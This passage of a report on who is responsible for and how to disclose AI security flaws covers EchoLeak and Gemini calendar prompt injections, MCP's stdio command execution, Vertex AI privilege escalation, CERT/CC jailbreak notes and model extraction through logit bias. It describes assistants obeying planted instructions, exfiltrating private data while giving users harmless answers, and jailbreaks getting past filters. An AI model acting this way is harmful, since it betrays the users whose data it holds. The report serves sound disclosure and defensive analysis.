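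Microsoft listed the flaw under Copilot, though the model came from OpenAI. That seems right, since all three defences that failed were Microsoft's, and Microsoft chose to give the model strangers' emails and confidential files at the same time. NVIDIA would assign the flaw the same way. But steps 3 to 5 also depended on the model following instructions in an email. A substitution test, with a different model in the same product, could have shown how much models differ in this respect.

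Google's Gemini had a similar flaw, which Miggo Security described in January 2026. An attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. Nothing happened until the victim asked Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether they were free on Saturday. Gemini then read the invitation, summarised the victim's private meetings, and wrote the summary into a new calendar event, while giving the victim a harmless answer. Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could read that event. Google confirmed the flaw and added protections.

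In this case, the attacker used no hidden link or outside address. Gemini is supposed to create calendar events, so Google couldn't block that action altogether. It had to distinguish events the user wanted from events a stranger had asked for. Google had strengthened Gemini after other researchers demonstrated attacks through calendar invitations in 2025, but Miggo still found an attack that worked.

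Google developed both the model and the product, so it could have repaired the flaw in either. It chose the product, as Microsoft had. This suggests that the choice depends more on what engineers can repair quickly than on which company owns which part. Neither repair enabled the underlying model to tell instructions from data reliably, a problem no developer has yet solved. The next feature that lets either assistant send, share or save something could therefore give an attacker another route.

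A model's developer still has reason to act, because training the model to resist hidden text would also help other products, as in the Ledgerhand example.

### "Expected" behaviour in the Model Context Protocol

The most contested recent case concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to tools. The tool's side of the connection is called a server, even when it runs on the user's own computer. To start a local server, an application gives Anthropic's software development kit (SDK) a command, such as "run this Python file". The SDK runs the command and exchanges text with the new program through its standard input and output, a method known as stdio.

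The SDK runs any command it receives. If the command does not start an MCP server, the application gets an error message, but only after the command has run. This is harmless when the application's developer wrote the command, but an attacker who can choose the command gains control of the computer.

OX Security found this while testing GPT Researcher, an application that let users enter the command. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that the researchers first assumed the fault lay in the adapters GPT Researcher used from the agent framework LangChain, then traced it through them to Anthropic's code. They could have stopped at any step and named a different party.

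OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* (April 2026) attributes the flaw to the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The 200,000 servers in the title are an upper estimate, and OX counted about 7,000 that were publicly accessible. OX also ran commands on six companies' live platforms and placed a malicious test server in nine of 11 MCP directories.

The companies involved mostly gave the same answer. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author promotes an alternative product, quotes several of their replies from OX's report. Anthropic said it believed "this design does represent a secure default". LangChain said the application's author must check input from untrusted sources. FastMCP, another toolkit, said the specification calls for starting a program, and the code editor Cursor said its users must approve changes to the settings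 file.

Anthropic also told OX that the behaviour was not a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change", according to ITPro. That statement seems to concern attacks on code editors, where an agent alters the file that lists a user's MCP servers. It doesn't cover the GPT Researcher case, in which a stranger typed a command into a web page without any approval from the server's owner.

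#### Was the protocol at fault?

Anthropic's argument is reasonable. Every major programming language has a function for starting another program, and its maintainers do not treat that function as a vulnerability just because someone might pass it an attacker's command. Some of the applications also made mistakes. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes how Letta, a platform for building agents, left stdio out of its menu of connection types, but its server still accepted it. LangFlow let visitors configure MCP without logging in. The code editor Windsurf let its agent change the settings file without first showing the user the changes.

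The MCP project had already made client software responsible for preventing something close to the Windsurf case. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) requires applications that offer one-click installation of local servers to show the exact command, warn that it may be dangerous, and run it only if the user agrees. Delimarsky acknowledged that users might approve a malicious command anyway.

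OX's best counterexample is Flowise, a tool for building AI applications. Its developers knew about the risk, allowed only certain commands and removed special characters. OX got around this in one step, because one of the permitted commands could run other commands. The flyingpenguin post argues that this refutes Anthropic's position, since Flowise's developers did what Anthropic expects and their protections still failed.

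The Flowise case is an equally good argument against one of the changes OX wanted Anthropic to make, which was to build a list of permitted commands into the SDK. If that list included the command Flowise allowed, which developers commonly use to start MCP servers, the same trick would work against every application at once. It would be safer to let users choose only from complete commands that the developer has written in advance, as OX also recommends.

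OX also suggested that the SDK refuse to run arbitrary commands unless the developer sets an option with "unsafe" in its name. Hugging Face's "trust_remote_code" works in much the same way. OX's option might well have alerted developers who didn't realise that a setting for connecting to a tool could run any program on the machine. It would not have protected an application whose developers wanted users to enter their own commands, because they would have set the option.

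#### What changed

Anthropic left the design unchanged but revised its guidance to advise caution with stdio adapters. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* calls it fair to hold developers responsible for what they build, and notes that GitHub's installation withstood OX's tests. It adds that the number of successful attacks shows developers are not meeting this responsibility in practice. GitHub's result is poor evidence that thousands of other companies will be as careful.

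The CVE identifiers went to the applications. OX lists ten affected products, including LiteLLM and Windsurf, though it gives Bisheng and Jaaz the same identifier, presumably by mistake. The CVE Program's rules call for separate identifiers when a shared component can be used securely, so the assigners in effect accepted Anthropic's account. When OX published its list, three of the ten products had a patch, one had a warning, and the flaws in the other six had only been reported.

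Model Context Protocol's current *Security Policy* is clearer about the boundary. It states that a malicious local server can already run any code "by virtue of being run", and that the stdio connection is not a sandbox. Anyone who wants to run a local server with fewer privileges must enforce the separation themselves. The policy still covers injection flaws in the official SDKs.

The US National Security Agency divided the responsibility differently a month after OX's report. Its *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes the protocol as flexible and underspecified, and criticises the specification for leaving access control, logging and the expiry of login tokens to each developer. It also tells organisations to add their own controls, because they can't wait for a better specification.

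Anthropic introduced MCP, but a wider project now maintains it, and its largest revision appeared on 28 July 2026. In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026), who builds agent systems with MCP, welcomes some of the improvements but argues that the revision moves enforcement from the protocol to the companies and developers who use it. If Kale is right, responsibility for MCP is moving towards the application, the opposite of what happened with model files.

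### Google's "working as intended" reply

Google gave a similar answer about Vertex AI, its cloud platform for building and running AI systems. In this case, though, one company controlled nearly everything. *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) describes two ways for a user with few permissions to gain more. Both rely on service agents, accounts that Google creates so its services can act on a customer's behalf.

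One of them involves Ray on Vertex AI, where Google attaches a service agent to the cluster's main computer. Shparaga and Hasson found that a user with the "Viewer" role, which is supposed to be read-only, could get full control of that computer by clicking a link in Google's console. The user could then take the service agent's credentials and read or alter the customer's stored data. Ray's design relies on the host to control access to the cluster, and the host in this case, Vertex AI, gave access to viewers.

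The other method requires permission to update an agent. An attacker adds malicious code to one of the agent's tools, then steals the credentials of its service agent, which can read other users' chat sessions. Google has a somewhat better defence here, because someone who can change an agent's code should expect to be able to run code. It is less clear why the agent's account needed such wide access by default. Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, separately showed how an attacker could misuse the default permissions of deployed agents.

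Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the services were working as intended, but forwarded the report to its product team to decide whether a fix was needed. In the meantime, customers had to review who held the Viewer role. According to Abinaya of Cyber Security News, Google has since updated its documentation and recommends that customers replace the default service agent with their own account with only the permissions the agent needs.

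### Three principles and what they imply

People in these disputes rely on three principles, often without stating them. Responsibility might fall on whoever introduced the flaw, on whoever can fix it most easily, or on the user if the maker documented a safe way to use the product.

| Case | Who introduced the flaw? | Who can fix it most cheaply? | If documentation excuses the maker, who must act? |
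|---|---|---|---|
| Model files | The file's author, and the developers who chose pickle for weights | The maintainers of loading libraries and formats | The person who loads the file |
| Ray | Anyscale, which left out a login check | Anyscale, by requiring a token by default | The operator |
| EchoLeak and Gemini | The model's developer, and the product team that gave the model private data and strangers' text | The product's maker | Nobody; the victims used the products normally |
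| MCP | Anthropic according to OX, the application's developer according to Anthropic | Anthropic for a warning or option; each application for control over its commands | The application's developer |
| Vertex AI | Google, which set the default permissions | Google | The customer |

Holding the party that introduced the flaw responsible seems fair to most people and gives companies a reason to design carefully. This approach works reasonably well for Ray and Vertex AI, but with MCP, who introduced the flaw depends on how far back the investigator traces it. GPT Researcher's developers exposed the command, LangChain passed it along, Anthropic's SDK ran it, and the operating system allowed it. The approach can also assign responsibility to someone who will not or cannot help, such as a criminal who uploads a model or a developer who has no complete fix for prompt injection.

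Legal scholars call the party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost the "cheapest cost avoider", a term from Guido Calabresi's work on accident law. This principle can be used to decide who should repair a flaw without first establishing how the flaw arose. It best explains what happened with model files, EchoLeak and Gemini.

Fixing a flaw in a shared SDK can take less total work than fixing it in every application, but application developers may still do most of that work. As an invented example, suppose 2,000 applications use the same SDK, and each would need three hours of work to restrict its commands, or 6,000 hours in total. Changing the SDK might instead take 300 hours to build and test, plus an hour for each application to adapt, or 2,300 hours in total. The larger advantage of changing the SDK is that it can alert developers who would otherwise do nothing. If 10% of developers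 never respond, 200 applications stay vulnerable without the SDK change. With the change, those that install the new version might stop working, which their developers would notice.

Which fix is easiest also depends on the timescale. An operator can put a Ray cluster behind a firewall in an afternoon, while a new default takes months to reach users and doesn't protect those who never update. A company that can act quickly should not have to wait for its supplier, but the supplier still needs to fix the flaw.

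Critics could fairly object that this principle lets careless companies shift their work onto careful ones. Whoever maintains the most widely used component can nearly always protect the most people, so the duty to act would keep falling on the same few teams, some of them unpaid volunteers. Anyscale, Anthropic and Google can pay for the work, but a volunteer who maintains a small library may only be able to disable a dangerous feature and explain why.

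### When documentation should excuse the maker

Makers of powerful tools need some version of the third principle. Otherwise, any possible misuse would count as the maker's flaw, and nobody could safely publish a compiler or a database. Ray, for example, exists to run the programs people send it, and an SDK that could not start a local server would be useless to many developers.

A warning is a reasonable defence for a vendor only if users can follow it and the product is safe by default. Following PyTorch's documentation did not protect users while the restricted mode was vulnerable. A Vertex AI customer who gives an auditor a role called "Viewer" has no reason to suspect that the role gives full control of a computer. Anyscale's instruction to isolate Ray was clear and mostly sound, so its position in November 2023 was defensible.

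It became less so as the attacks continued. When thousands of people ignore a maker's instructions, that suggests a problem with the product as well as with its users. Once the maker knows this is happening, it should change the default if it can do so without destroying the product's purpose. By this standard, Anyscale should have started the change when reports of attacks appeared in early 2024, and operators would still have been responsible for protecting their clusters until it was ready. Google should remove the viewers' access to the Ray cluster, since it could grant that access separately to people who need it.

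It is harder to decide who should act in the case of MCP. OX has shown that many developers pass untrusted input to the SDK, but nobody has shown that any one change would stop most of the attacks without breaking legitimate uses. An explicit option for running arbitrary commands would be a modest, sensible step, but applications would still need to restrict who can set a command.

One party can fix a flaw before all of them agree on who is to blame. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenCode, a programming agent, that let a malicious MCP server run code on a developer's Windows computer. Pillar Security reported it at the end of August 2026. Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, replied a month later that malicious MCP servers were outside its threat model, yet it released a fix on 28 September. Anomaly did not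 issue a CVE identifier or an advisory with the fix, so scanning tools could not alert people with older versions to update.

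## How is a flaw reported when it affects many companies' models?

Ray and MCP each had a maintainer whom critics could name, but some AI flaws have no such maintainer or have many. A transferable flaw works, with little change, on models from several developers, so whoever finds it has to decide which developers to tell and how.

### Who owns an algorithm?

The extreme case is CERT/CC's March 2020 note on adversarial examples, which covers every classifier trained by gradient descent. Its number, VU#425163, comes from CERT/CC's own series, not the CVE list. CERT/CC called the flaw "a vulnerability in the algorithm". Even a very small change to an input can make a classifier mislabel it, and known attacks took from seconds to weeks of computing time on ordinary hardware.

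The CERT/CC note attributes the flaw to the training method rather than to any particular trained model, so CERT/CC notified no vendors and listed none. It left the severity fields blank, so the note's score was 0. CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. In general, it recommended including altered inputs in the training data, which makes attacks harder but does not rule them out, and adding other defences around the classifier. Only people who build and run classifiers can follow this advice, and CERT/CC noted that they seldom disclose which algorithms they use.

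CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* returns to the case under the heading "Who Owns an Algorithm?" and says there was nobody obvious to coordinate with. Particular instances of the flaw are easier to report. For example, the 2020 note describes an attack on Tesla's Autopilot in which stickers on a closed road course made the car change lanes. Someone who finds an attack like that can report it to Tesla.

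An algorithm with no owner can sometimes be replaced. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some algorithms that protect the internet. According to LaPresse's *Cybersicurezza, nota congiunta di OpenAI e Anthropic* (2026), the companies told the US government, which wants a faster move to newer standards based on different mathematics. CERT/CC had no comparable replacement to recommend for gradient descent.

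### Two notes on jailbreaks

CERT/CC named the companies when it began publishing notes on jailbreaks. It told OpenAI about Time Bandit, a jailbreak of ChatGPT-4o, on 16 December 2024, and 45 days later published VU#733789, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025). When CERT/CC tested the jailbreak, ChatGPT removed the prompt for violating its usage policies and then answered it anyway. A filter had apparently recognised the request but not stopped the model from answering, so part of the fault may have been in how OpenAI connected the filter to the model.

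CERT/CC reported that OpenAI had mitigated the flaw and quoted a spokesperson who thanked the finder but did not describe the change. However, the vendor section of the same note lists OpenAI's status as "Unknown" and includes no statement from the company.

The second note, CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211, 2025), covers two jailbreaks that worked on many services with almost the same wording. One finder called his jailbreak Inception, and the other has no name. CERT/CC listed eight services as affected by Inception: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. It listed the same services, except Meta AI, for the unnamed jailbreak. The note came out on 25 April 2025, and the companies had very different amounts of warning.

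| Company | Told in 2025 | Days before publication | Recorded status for Inception | Statement recorded |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Not affected | Yes |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | Unknown | No |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | Unknown | No |
| X, for Grok | 8 April | 17 | Unknown | No |
| Microsoft, for Copilot | No entry | – | No entry | No |

DeepSeek replied on 27 March. The finder's example had apparently shown the model revealing "internal parameters" and a "system prompt", but DeepSeek said the model had made these up, so no information had leaked. It classed the report as "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than "an architectural-level vulnerability". DeepSeek did not deny that the jailbreak worked, and CERT/CC's description lists DeepSeek as affected, yet DeepSeek's status is recorded as "Not Affected".

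CERT/CC also publishes the note as a machine-readable file, which is more misleading. CERT/CC supports only two statuses in these files, affected and not affected, so the file omits the companies marked "Unknown" and lists only DeepSeek, as not affected. A security tool that relied on the status fields would find no affected company for two jailbreaks that CERT/CC called systemic.

CERT/CC wrote that various affected vendors had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak, but did not say which vendors or what they had changed. Some may well have fixed the problem without replying formally, as OpenAI seems to have done with Time Bandit. A customer choosing between the services still can't tell from the note which remain vulnerable.

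Neither note includes a CVE identifier. CERT/CC can issue them, but it used only its own numbers for these jailbreaks. It considered the two jailbreaks in VU#667211 low in severity on their own, and was more concerned that they worked on so many services.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Notes Database* contains no comparable note for most of the period from mid-January to late October 2026. The AI notes from those months concern particular programs. Several cover SGLang, which is software for serving models, and one covers the agent framework CrewAI. In the CrewAI note, Cullen (2026), who also wrote both jailbreak notes, was able to record a CVE identifier, an "Affected" status and a reply in which the company identified the module it had forgotten to block.

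CERT/CC still coordinates flaws that involve many vendors. In October 2026 it published a note about six makers of security software, including Apple and OpenSSL, whose products apply a certificate rule inconsistently, and each maker can correct its own code.

Companies can fix some transferable flaws in AI products separately. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) describes similar flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that an attacker could exploit through a single malicious entry in a project's task list. Each company could change its own agent software without waiting for the others, and all three released mitigations. Anthropic's flaw received the identifier CVE-2026-54316.

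### A disclosure that changed two companies' interfaces

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that a customer could extract part of a commercial model by sending it ordinary requests. Their disclosure led Google and OpenAI to make changes.

The attack relies on how a language model chooses its next token. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and there may be 100,000 of them. It calculates the scores from a much shorter list of h hidden numbers:

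scores = W · g(p)

Here p is the prompt, g(p) is the list of hidden numbers, and W is the weight matrix of the model's last layer. The lists of scores can vary in only h independent ways, however many prompts someone sends. Someone who collects more than h complete lists can therefore work out h and recover W up to an unknown linear transformation.

Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. For the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, they measured only the hidden dimension, h, and estimated that recovering the whole last layer would cost under $2,000. They did not recover any other layers, and thought the attack probably couldn't be extended to steal a whole model.

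Most language models have a last layer of this kind, so the underlying weakness was nearly as general as the one in VU#425163, but exploiting it depended on what a provider's interface offered. Providers don't normally show the complete list of scores, so the researchers had to reconstruct it from two interface features. One reported the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and the other, called logit bias, let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so it was not vulnerable.

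The researchers give a timeline in a companion post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They thought of the method in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial interfaces. In December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable. They also told several popular services that were not vulnerable, in case a variant of the method worked on them. OpenAI gave permission before the researchers extracted anything from its models, and later confirmed that the researchers' figure for gpt-3.5-turbo was correct. The researchers agreed not to publish the figure and destroyed the data.

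Google changed its interface after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI did so on 3 March 2024. Both companies limited requests that combine logit bias with token probabilities, which makes the attack considerably more expensive but not impossible.

A jailbreak would have been harder to handle in this way, especially for an independent researcher. Here, customers could see whether a provider offered logit bias, so it was fairly easy to tell which services might be vulnerable. The providers could restrict one feature without retraining anything, and they had a strong motive to do so because the attack exposed their trade secrets. The finders were also unusually well connected, since most of them worked at Google DeepMind and one worked at OpenAI.

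### Why it is hard to tell everyone

The finder first has to work out which models are affected, usually by trying the attack on each one. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds in 10% of attempts on each of eight services, and the finder makes 20 attempts on each. The chance of at least one success on a given service is about 88%, but the chance of at least one on all eight is about 35%. The finder would need 48 attempts per service, or 384 in total, to have a 95% chance of identifying all eight. Some of the companies may forbid this testing.

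A shared record of test results would save other people from repeating this work. AVID (2026) has published one for a jailbreak that affects several developers' models. It gives each model's score in 0DIN's tests and the randomness setting used. This is more useful than a list of company names because developers can see which of their models 0DIN tested. The record doesn't identify the products built on those models, and FLARE-AI's suggested recipients don't cover them either.

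The companies then have to be willing to share what they know. A developer that receives a report may suspect that its rivals have the same flaw, but passing on the details could reveal how its own safeguards work. Competitors also have to consider competition law when they exchange technical information. Meserole told a US congressional subcommittee in June that companies need clear guidance on what security information they may share under antitrust and export-control law (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). A developer also has little commercial reason to help a rival fix a jailbreak unless it expects help in return.

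Each extra recipient also makes a leak more likely. If each one independently had a 2% chance of leaking a report, the chance of a leak would be 15% with eight recipients and 64% with 50. A leaked jailbreak is particularly easy to misuse because the text that reproduces it is usually the whole attack, whereas attackers who learn of an ordinary vulnerability may still have to write an exploit.

A coordinator could tell companies in stages, or send the working example only to those that need it. Companies told later would have less time to respond. X had 17 days' notice of the jailbreaks in VU#667211, 33 fewer than the first companies notified. CERT/CC does not give the reason, but it could simply have had trouble finding the right contact.

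Models with public weights are the hardest case because they have no single operator. Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek have all published weights, but the note VU#667211 concerns their online services. A company that runs a downloaded copy would not learn from the note whether that copy is vulnerable. The model's supplier may have stopped the jailbreak with a filter on its online service, which does not protect downloaded copies.

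Nobody has a complete list of the people running these copies, so a coordinator can't warn them all privately. It can tell the developer first, to allow time to prepare advice or new weights (which may or may not count as a fix), and then publish the flaw to warn everyone else, but attackers will read the announcement too. The danger is greatest for companies that have built the model into a public product. A criminal running a private copy has less need of a jailbreak, because further training can remove the model's refusals.

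### What developers share with each other

The main known channel between developers belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the industry supports. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they all signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

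- vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning
- threats, such as information about people trying to gain access to models or manipulate them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with developing biological weapons

The agreement focuses on major risks to national security and public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced cyberattacks. It might well cover a jailbreak that produces bomb-making instructions, but probably not one that produces insults. The Forum had already tried something similar on a smaller scale when it helped notify researchers at other companies about several jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing.

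Members can share a flaw under the agreement before anyone has used it to cause harm. By contrast, the Frontier Model Forum describes incident reporting as happening after the event and typically going one way, from industry to an authority.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have used the channel to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum said these exchanges had helped members make their models safer, and that its legal arrangements protected intellectual property and complied with antitrust law. It has also used the shared information to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could have both harmless and dangerous uses.

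The Forum did not say how many flaws members shared or how long a report took to reach every member, and it gave no example of a flaw that one company fixed because another had reported it. Its account is good evidence that the channel works at a basic level, but outsiders can't tell whether members share most of the transferable flaws they know about or only a few. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, but they might not have seen exchanges on a private channel.

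Developers may be more willing to cooperate when they are the victims. *Frontier Model Forum*, a commentary citing Bloomberg, reports that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced that they were using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese companies that copy their models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. All three companies lose money if a competitor copies their work, whereas the harm from a jailbreak mostly falls on other people.

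The other limitation is that not every developer belongs to the Forum. Three of the eight services that CERT/CC listed for Inception belong to non-members: DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, which develops Grok. The Forum said in February 2026 that it intended to try sharing information with other frontier AI companies, but in his June testimony Meserole mentioned only the six members as parties to the agreement. For now, an outside researcher who finds another jailbreak like Inception would have to contact those three developers separately or ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC to do it.

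## When should details be published, and what counts as a fix?

People who find a flaw normally wait for a fix before publishing the details. But many AI flaws have only a partial fix, and some fixes never reach everyone at risk.

### Repair at each stage

The times below are rough estimates for a developer that starts work promptly.

| Repair | Time to prepare | Who must install it? | Do old copies stay exposed? |
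|---|---|---|---|
| Patch a library or application | Days to weeks | Everyone who runs it, and every company whose product includes it | Yes, until each one updates |
| Change a filter on a hosted service | Hours to weeks | Only the provider | Not on the service, but downloaded copies get no protection |
| Retrain a hosted model | Weeks to months | The provider, plus customers who chose to stay on a particular version | Yes, while the provider keeps the old version available |
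| Withdraw or replace public weights | Minutes to withdraw, weeks to months to replace | Everyone who downloaded or fine-tuned them | Yes, indefinitely |
| Change a configuration | Minutes to hours for each installation | Whoever runs the installation | Yes, wherever nobody makes the change |

The slow part of patching a library usually comes after the fixed version is released, because other companies have to put it into their products and their customers then have to install the updated products. Wang and colleagues judged that almost half of the AI services that responded to their scan were running versions with known vulnerabilities.

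A filter is often the quickest response to a jailbreak, because the provider can change it for all customers at once. But it can be easy to bypass, as LlamaIndex's maintainers discovered.

Retraining changes the model's behaviour, so it can help every product that uses the model. It takes longer because the developer has to prepare examples, train the model and check that it has not become worse at other tasks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned in an early report on the subject that patches for machine-learning flaws are often only partly effective, and can be expensive or reduce performance. It therefore recommended that disclosures emphasise mitigations, which reduce the risk without removing the flaw. It also expected users to do more of the work, since vendors would be unable or unwilling to repair many systems completely.

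Flaws are hardest to fix in models whose weights are public. A publisher can delete a file from Hugging Face in minutes, but it can't recall copies already downloaded. If it publishes a replacement, anyone who fine-tuned the old file has to repeat that work on the new one. Some models have nobody to produce a replacement. In *Building Trust* (2024), Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues at the software company Red Hat found no common process for handling reports about public models. Some publishers had obscure processes of their own, and others might have had none.

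A company can combine these repairs. The company behind Ledgerhand, the invented bookkeeping assistant that emailed private data to a stranger, could start requiring approval for every email today. The developer of Corvid 3, the model Ledgerhand uses, could add a filter next week and release a retrained version in three months. The two companies might announce a "fix" on different dates and mean different things by the word.

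### When is a statistical flaw fixed?

Some repairs need only one or two tests to confirm. If Ledgerhand's maker removes the email tool, no hidden text in an invoice can make the product send an email. Retraining Corvid 3 to ignore hidden text would probably make the attack rarer but not impossible, so the developer would have to estimate how often it still worked.

Suppose the developer tries the attack 300 times on the retrained model and it never works. If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on p:

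(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The true rate could be zero, but the test results are also consistent with any rate up to about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this upper bound. The last column below assumes that the true rate equals this bound.

| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 1,000 attempts |
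|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 9.5% |

If an attack succeeds 0.1% of the time, for example, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Reducing Ledgerhand's original rate of about 14% to 0.1% would be a large improvement, but an attacker who can send 1,000 invoices would still have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. A low success rate protects much better if the provider also notices repeated attempts and blocks the sender.

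These figures apply only to the attacks the developer tested, and attackers adapt. Suppose there are 10,000 ways to word the hidden instruction. After retraining, 9,900 of them never work and the other 100 work 20% of the time. A tester who picks a wording at random for each attempt will succeed only 0.2% of the time and has a 55% chance of seeing 300 failures in a row. But an attacker who finds one of the 100 can keep using it and succeed 20% of the time.

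Developers therefore need testers who try to defeat the repair. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a similar proposal from OpenAI for critical flaws in ordinary software, which includes using advanced models to look for related flaws and ways around a patch before the patch is released. A model's developer could do the same after retraining. It should also repeat the tests on later versions, since further training may bring the weakness back.

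There is no agreed attack success rate below which a flaw counts as fixed. The acceptable rate depends on the harm and on how many attempts an attacker can make, so a universal threshold would probably not work. A developer could instead publish its measurements, such as 14 successes in 100 attempts before the change and none in 3,000 afterwards, and describe the attacks it tried. Customers could then judge whether the fix was good enough for their own use.

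### The 90-day convention

Google's Project Zero, a team that searches widely used software for vulnerabilities, popularized the 90-day disclosure deadline. The deadline gives the vendor time to fix the problem and a reason not to ignore the report. It is only a convention, and any legal deadlines for notifying authorities apply separately.

The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes an argument by Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, that AI tools have broken the four assumptions behind the convention:

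1. The finder is probably the only person who knows about the flaw.
2. Anyone else who discovers it will need time to do so.
3. The vendor has a comfortable head start in preparing a fix.
4. Once the fix is out, attackers need days or weeks to work backwards from it to a working exploit.

Anand's examples all come from ordinary software in 2026. When he reported a flaw that let customers of an online shop pay nothing, he learned that ten other people had reported it in the previous six weeks. He then used a language model to turn published patches for React, a popular web framework, into an exploit in 30 minutes. In a Linux case, a researcher agreed a five-day embargo with distributors, but it ended within hours when other people published the same class of flaw. No distributor had a patch ready. Anand wants shorter deadlines and vendors to start fixing critical flaws as soon as they receive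 a report.

Broader figures support his point about speed. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck measured a median of 120 days between a flaw's publication and its first exploitation in 2025, and 80 days in the first half of 2026. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reports that another company, Recorded Future, put the average at 72 hours in 2025 and 24 hours in 2026. The two companies evidently measure different things, but both found a large drop.

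It is less clear that attackers are exploiting many more flaws. Business Standard found no rise by July in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Greig (2026) reported in The Record that Google's researchers had counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities for the year by the end of August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The researchers thought attackers might be using AI to study patches because this was easier than finding new flaws.

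Anand's argument applies unevenly to AI systems. It is strong for jailbreaks, which people often discover without special skills and post on social media. It is also strong for open-source agent software, because anyone can compare the old and new code. A silent patch like OpenCode's is particularly risky here, because an attacker can study the change while most users have no reason to update quickly.

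The fourth assumption matters much less for hosted services. When a provider changes a filter on its own servers, outsiders can't see the code and customers have nothing to install, so publishing soon afterward is fairly safe if the change works. Retraining may take longer than 90 days, though, and setting a deadline doesn't ensure that the repair will be complete.

A single deadline for everything makes little sense. For a flaw in a model, a finder might give the developer a short deadline to introduce a filter or warn customers, and wait longer before publishing the exact prompts. The longer wait protects nobody if others are already using the prompts.

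Some projects have started to vary their disclosure rules by severity. Clubic reports that since 26 October 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, have asked finders to report low and medium severity flaws in public. They handle only more serious ones in private. This saves work, but it would suit AI products only if finders could judge severity, which may depend on what each customer has connected to the model.

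OpenAI's plan does not specify how long to delay publication. Maintainers would first confirm the flaw and test a fix, then tell selected organisations, governments and a wider group of operators before publishing. They would revisit the schedule if attackers began using the flaw, if details leaked, if a public patch revealed it, or if slow repairs put users at greater risk. The plan grew out of two flaws in the web language PHP. The security firm Calif found one of them with an OpenAI model, and another firm, Wiz, found both independently. This is some evidence that Anand's first assumption has failed.

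### How the flood of reports affects AI flaws

VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE records for 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, listed 97,664 the next morning, about twice its total for 2025. In June, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams still expected about 66,000 for the year, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the growth to people using AI to search for flaws. Few of these records concern AI systems, but the same people and databases have to handle AI vulnerabilities and all the others.

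Those people have less time for each report. CISA's vulnerability team was handling 360 to 400 cases at once in August, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). Participants at a July forum told the CVE Program (2026) that checking and sorting reports had become the main bottleneck, and some had seen the number of reports increase tenfold or more. A report that needs 59 attempts to reproduce is less likely to get attention than one that a developer can confirm in a minute.

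The security company JFrog examined 55 advisories that appeared in July, many of them about the database software SQLite, and concluded that 54 were fabricated, probably by a language model (Berger, 2026, *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*). One cited a flaw at line 3,555 of a file that had only 2,706 lines. Another described a function that did not yet exist in the SQLite version it named. Several still appeared in the US National Vulnerability Database with ratings of high or critical. On the day JFrog published its analysis, MITRE, which runs the CVE Program, appeared to have rejected the whole batch (Coopersmith, 2026, *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*).

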